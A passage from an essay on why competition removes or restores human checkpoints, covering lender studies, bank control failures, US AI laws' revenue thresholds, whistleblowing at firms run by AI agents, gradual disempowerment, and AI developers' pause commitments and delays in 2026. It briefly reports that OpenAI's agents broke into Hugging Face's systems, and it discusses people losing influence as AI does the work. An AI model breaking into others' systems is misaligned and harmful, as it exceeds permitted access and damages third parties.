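Yannelis and Zhang (2021), in *Competition and Selection in Credit Markets*, explain why competition could reduce checks on borrowers even if no customer asked for it. Much of the cost of checking is fixed. If a fraud-detection system costs $1 million a year, a lender with 100,000 applicants pays $10 per applicant, but if five lenders split those applicants equally, each pays $50 per applicant. Some will decide the system isn't worth the money. All of them then face a riskier pool of borrowers, and interest rates can rise. Yannelis and Zhang found evidence for this in US car loans. AI checks would weaken the effect if they were cheap and strengthen it if they were expensive, as StrongDM's test runs are.

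Hu, Chen and Dong found that a Chinese lender became more careful when it faced competition from Ant Group, the technology company behind the payment service Alipay. The lender makes loans against borrowers' cars through local branches, and the study compared branches in cities where Ant lent a lot with branches in cities where it lent little. Branches that faced more competition made fewer loans and lent less against each car. They did not raise their interest rates, and their default rates were no higher. The researchers think the lender feared that Ant would use its data to take the best borrowers, leaving the branches with applicants who needed a closer look.

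Dubey (2024), in *Home Is Where Your FinTech Loan Is*, found that extra personal lending by LendingClub, a US online lender, increased mortgage lending in the same areas without raising mortgage defaults. This is reassuring about defaults, but it does not show how carefully the mortgage lenders checked applicants.

Competition thus seems to weaken checks when it leaves a lender with too few customers to pay for them, and to strengthen checks when the lender fears attracting borrowers its rivals have rejected. New firms also probably didn't cause the failures at NatWest and TD, which began before digital banks could have taken many of their customers. The clearest case of an established firm dropping a control for competitive reasons is still MF Global, which removed trade limits to please customers who wanted speed. There is little evidence that established firms remove human checkpoints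 specifically because of new rivals.

### What brings checkpoints back

A rule that binds every firm takes away the advantage of dropping a check, as the market access rule did for brokers that had competed on speed. But New York's inspection stations also worked under common rules, which the state enforced. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Competition from rival stations still influenced inspection results in those years, except for cars on which cheating was harder. A binding rule therefore works better if it also makes evasion difficult, for example through software that rejects transactions that break it.

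Losses can lead a firm to restore a check even if no regulator requires it. Amazon, for instance, added peer review after its outage in China. But losses have this effect only if the firm pays for its own mistakes. Suppose a check costs $200,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $50 million accident by one percentage point. It prevents an average loss of $500,000 a year, so a large company that would have to pay the full $50 million should keep it.

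Now suppose a start-up owns only $2 million and the accident would harm outsiders. The firm would go bankrupt after paying $2 million, so the check saves its owners only about $20,000 a year, and they would be better off financially without it. This is a reason to expect weaker controls at young firms, whether or not they use AI. Their owners may still keep the check because they care about the victims or hope the firm will one day be worth far more than $2 million.

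Insurance could correct this. An insurer that covered the whole $50 million would have to charge at least $500,000 a year more if the start-up dropped the check, so keeping it would be cheaper. But to set that price, the insurer must know roughly how often accidents happen with and without the check, and there are few records for firms where AI agents do the work. A small firm also doesn't have to buy that much cover unless a law or a customer requires it.

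Business customers often do require some assurance, usually a SOC 2 report on security. The report can protect the buyer's data, but the allegations against Delve suggest it may be a weak control if the buyer only wants a document for its files. Gomez and colleagues found that outside checks on AI developers were mostly security certificates and narrow tests of particular models, with little evidence that anyone outside examined how the companies were run.

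Firms also adopt checks on their own. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older control mechanisms, such as the second signature and the football referee, and concluded that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. This is encouraging, but a list of well-known mechanisms leaves out rules that a firm tried and then dropped because its competitors didn't follow.

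### Which firms the AI laws leave out

US states have begun to require some checks by law, mainly from large AI developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report an incident. Only developers with at least $500 million in revenue must publish a framework, but the reporting duty and whistleblower protections cover any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale that only the biggest training runs reach. Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, but only for large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's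 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A start-up that earned $200 million in 2027 and released a model as capable as the leading ones would not have to publish a framework in either New York or California. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so even if the start-up earned $1 billion in 2028, its duty there would begin only in 2029. Much can go wrong at a firm below a $500 million threshold. Monzo had millions of customers and years of failing controls while its revenue was still well under that amount.

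Legislators have a good reason for the revenue threshold, because a compliance team costs a small company a much larger share of its revenue. Few companies with revenue under $500 million can afford to train a leading model, so the gap is probably narrow at present. It would widen if better training methods let smaller companies catch up with less computing power, because they could then stay below both the revenue and computing thresholds.

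Most AI-native firms fall outside these laws because they use AI models but do not develop them. Medvi's expected sales for 2026 were more than three times New York's threshold, yet none of these duties would apply to it. It must still obey the ordinary laws on advertising and medicines, but no law of this kind specifies how many people must check its AI-generated advertisements.

### What oversight loses with the people

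Removing a human checkpoint also removes someone who knows what the firm is doing. That person may notice a problem nobody asked them to look for, as NatWest's cash-centre staff noticed the musty banknotes. They can also refuse an order, or later tell a regulator or a court what happened. Much of the public record on Monzo and TD comes from what employees wrote at the time.

The chance that someone reports a fraud can fall sharply when fewer employees know about it. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it to the authorities. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 64%. If AI agents do most of the work and only five people know, it is 10%. The real difference is probably smaller, because employees influence one another and people in a large group may each expect someone else to speak up.

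The logs that AI agents keep can make up for some of this, and a firm could also instruct its agents to report suspicious payments to the board. But managers usually control the logs and the instructions, and they may be the ones committing the fraud. California's whistleblower protections shield employees from retaliation, so they help less at a company with hardly any employees.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to whole societies. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. The paper argues that if AI does the work, that dependence weakens and people slowly lose influence, even if no AI system turns against them. Competition speeds this up, because organisations that keep people in roles where they slow the work lose out to those that don't.

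One reply is that people can hold power without doing the work. Shareholders control companies they have never worked for, and pensioners vote. Citizens could also use AI to monitor officials and companies more closely than any newspaper can today. On this view, keeping ownership, voting rights and courts working matters much more than keeping jobs in the accounts department.

The reply is convincing as long as those rights remain enforceable. Kulveit and his co-authors doubt they will, because a government that no longer needs its citizens' labour or taxes has less reason to respect their votes. The bank cases partly support both sides. Software did much of the work that ended Starling's breaches, but the pressure to end them came from a regulator staffed by people. Some TD employees recognised the money laundering, but that was not enough to stop it.

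### How the argument fares with AI developers

Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up, which was a human checkpoint on a very large scale. Anthropic was younger than OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so in this case a newcomer introduced the checkpoint. OpenAI published its own framework a few months later, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024.

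Anthropic's chief executive thinks this kind of imitation is common and calls it a "Race to the Top" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Amodei has an interest in this account, but it points to competition for staff, which the five steps leave out. Recruits may prefer an employer with more checks. This pressure would weaken if AI did more of the research and developers needed fewer recruits.

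In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. This fits the claim that competition removes checkpoints, and Amodei writes that a race to the bottom driven by commercial competition is "very real". He now considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In July, 1,386 employees of rival AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace.

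Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the dilemma in which each of two prisoners gains by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. But developers have slowed down on their own. Sam Altman said that OpenAI paused its model training after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The accident restored a checkpoint, at least for a while. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that companies needed predictable and verifiable ones and still seemed to lack serious preventive controls.

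On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the critics said Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and they cited the commitments it had dropped in February. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

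Six days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security that protects it from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The dates don't establish whether the critics influenced Anthropic, which may have decided on the delay before they published.

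Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The figure is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

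These views are compatible. Anthropic could lose customers by delaying its next model six weeks, even if the delay hardly changes when the world reaches a dangerous level of AI. Lifland's estimate also does not measure whether the delay achieves the purpose Anthropic gave for it. If its staff use the six weeks to fix a security flaw that would have let someone steal the model, the checkpoint will have worked even if dangerous AI arrives no later. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the checkpoint worked unless Anthropic or its resident assessors publish what changed.

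Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop later ones. Lifland expects this wait to have more effect than the pretraining delay. If it continued throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, he expects it to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. Their result depends on that model's assumptions, so it does not independently confirm Lifland's. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, regards 14 days as hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop.

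Amodei proposes a law that would impose a waiting period on every frontier developer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. It would do for AI developers what the market access rule did for brokers. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants it to be longer and paired with an agreement that includes China. A US law alone would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei estimates that the American lead over them is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.
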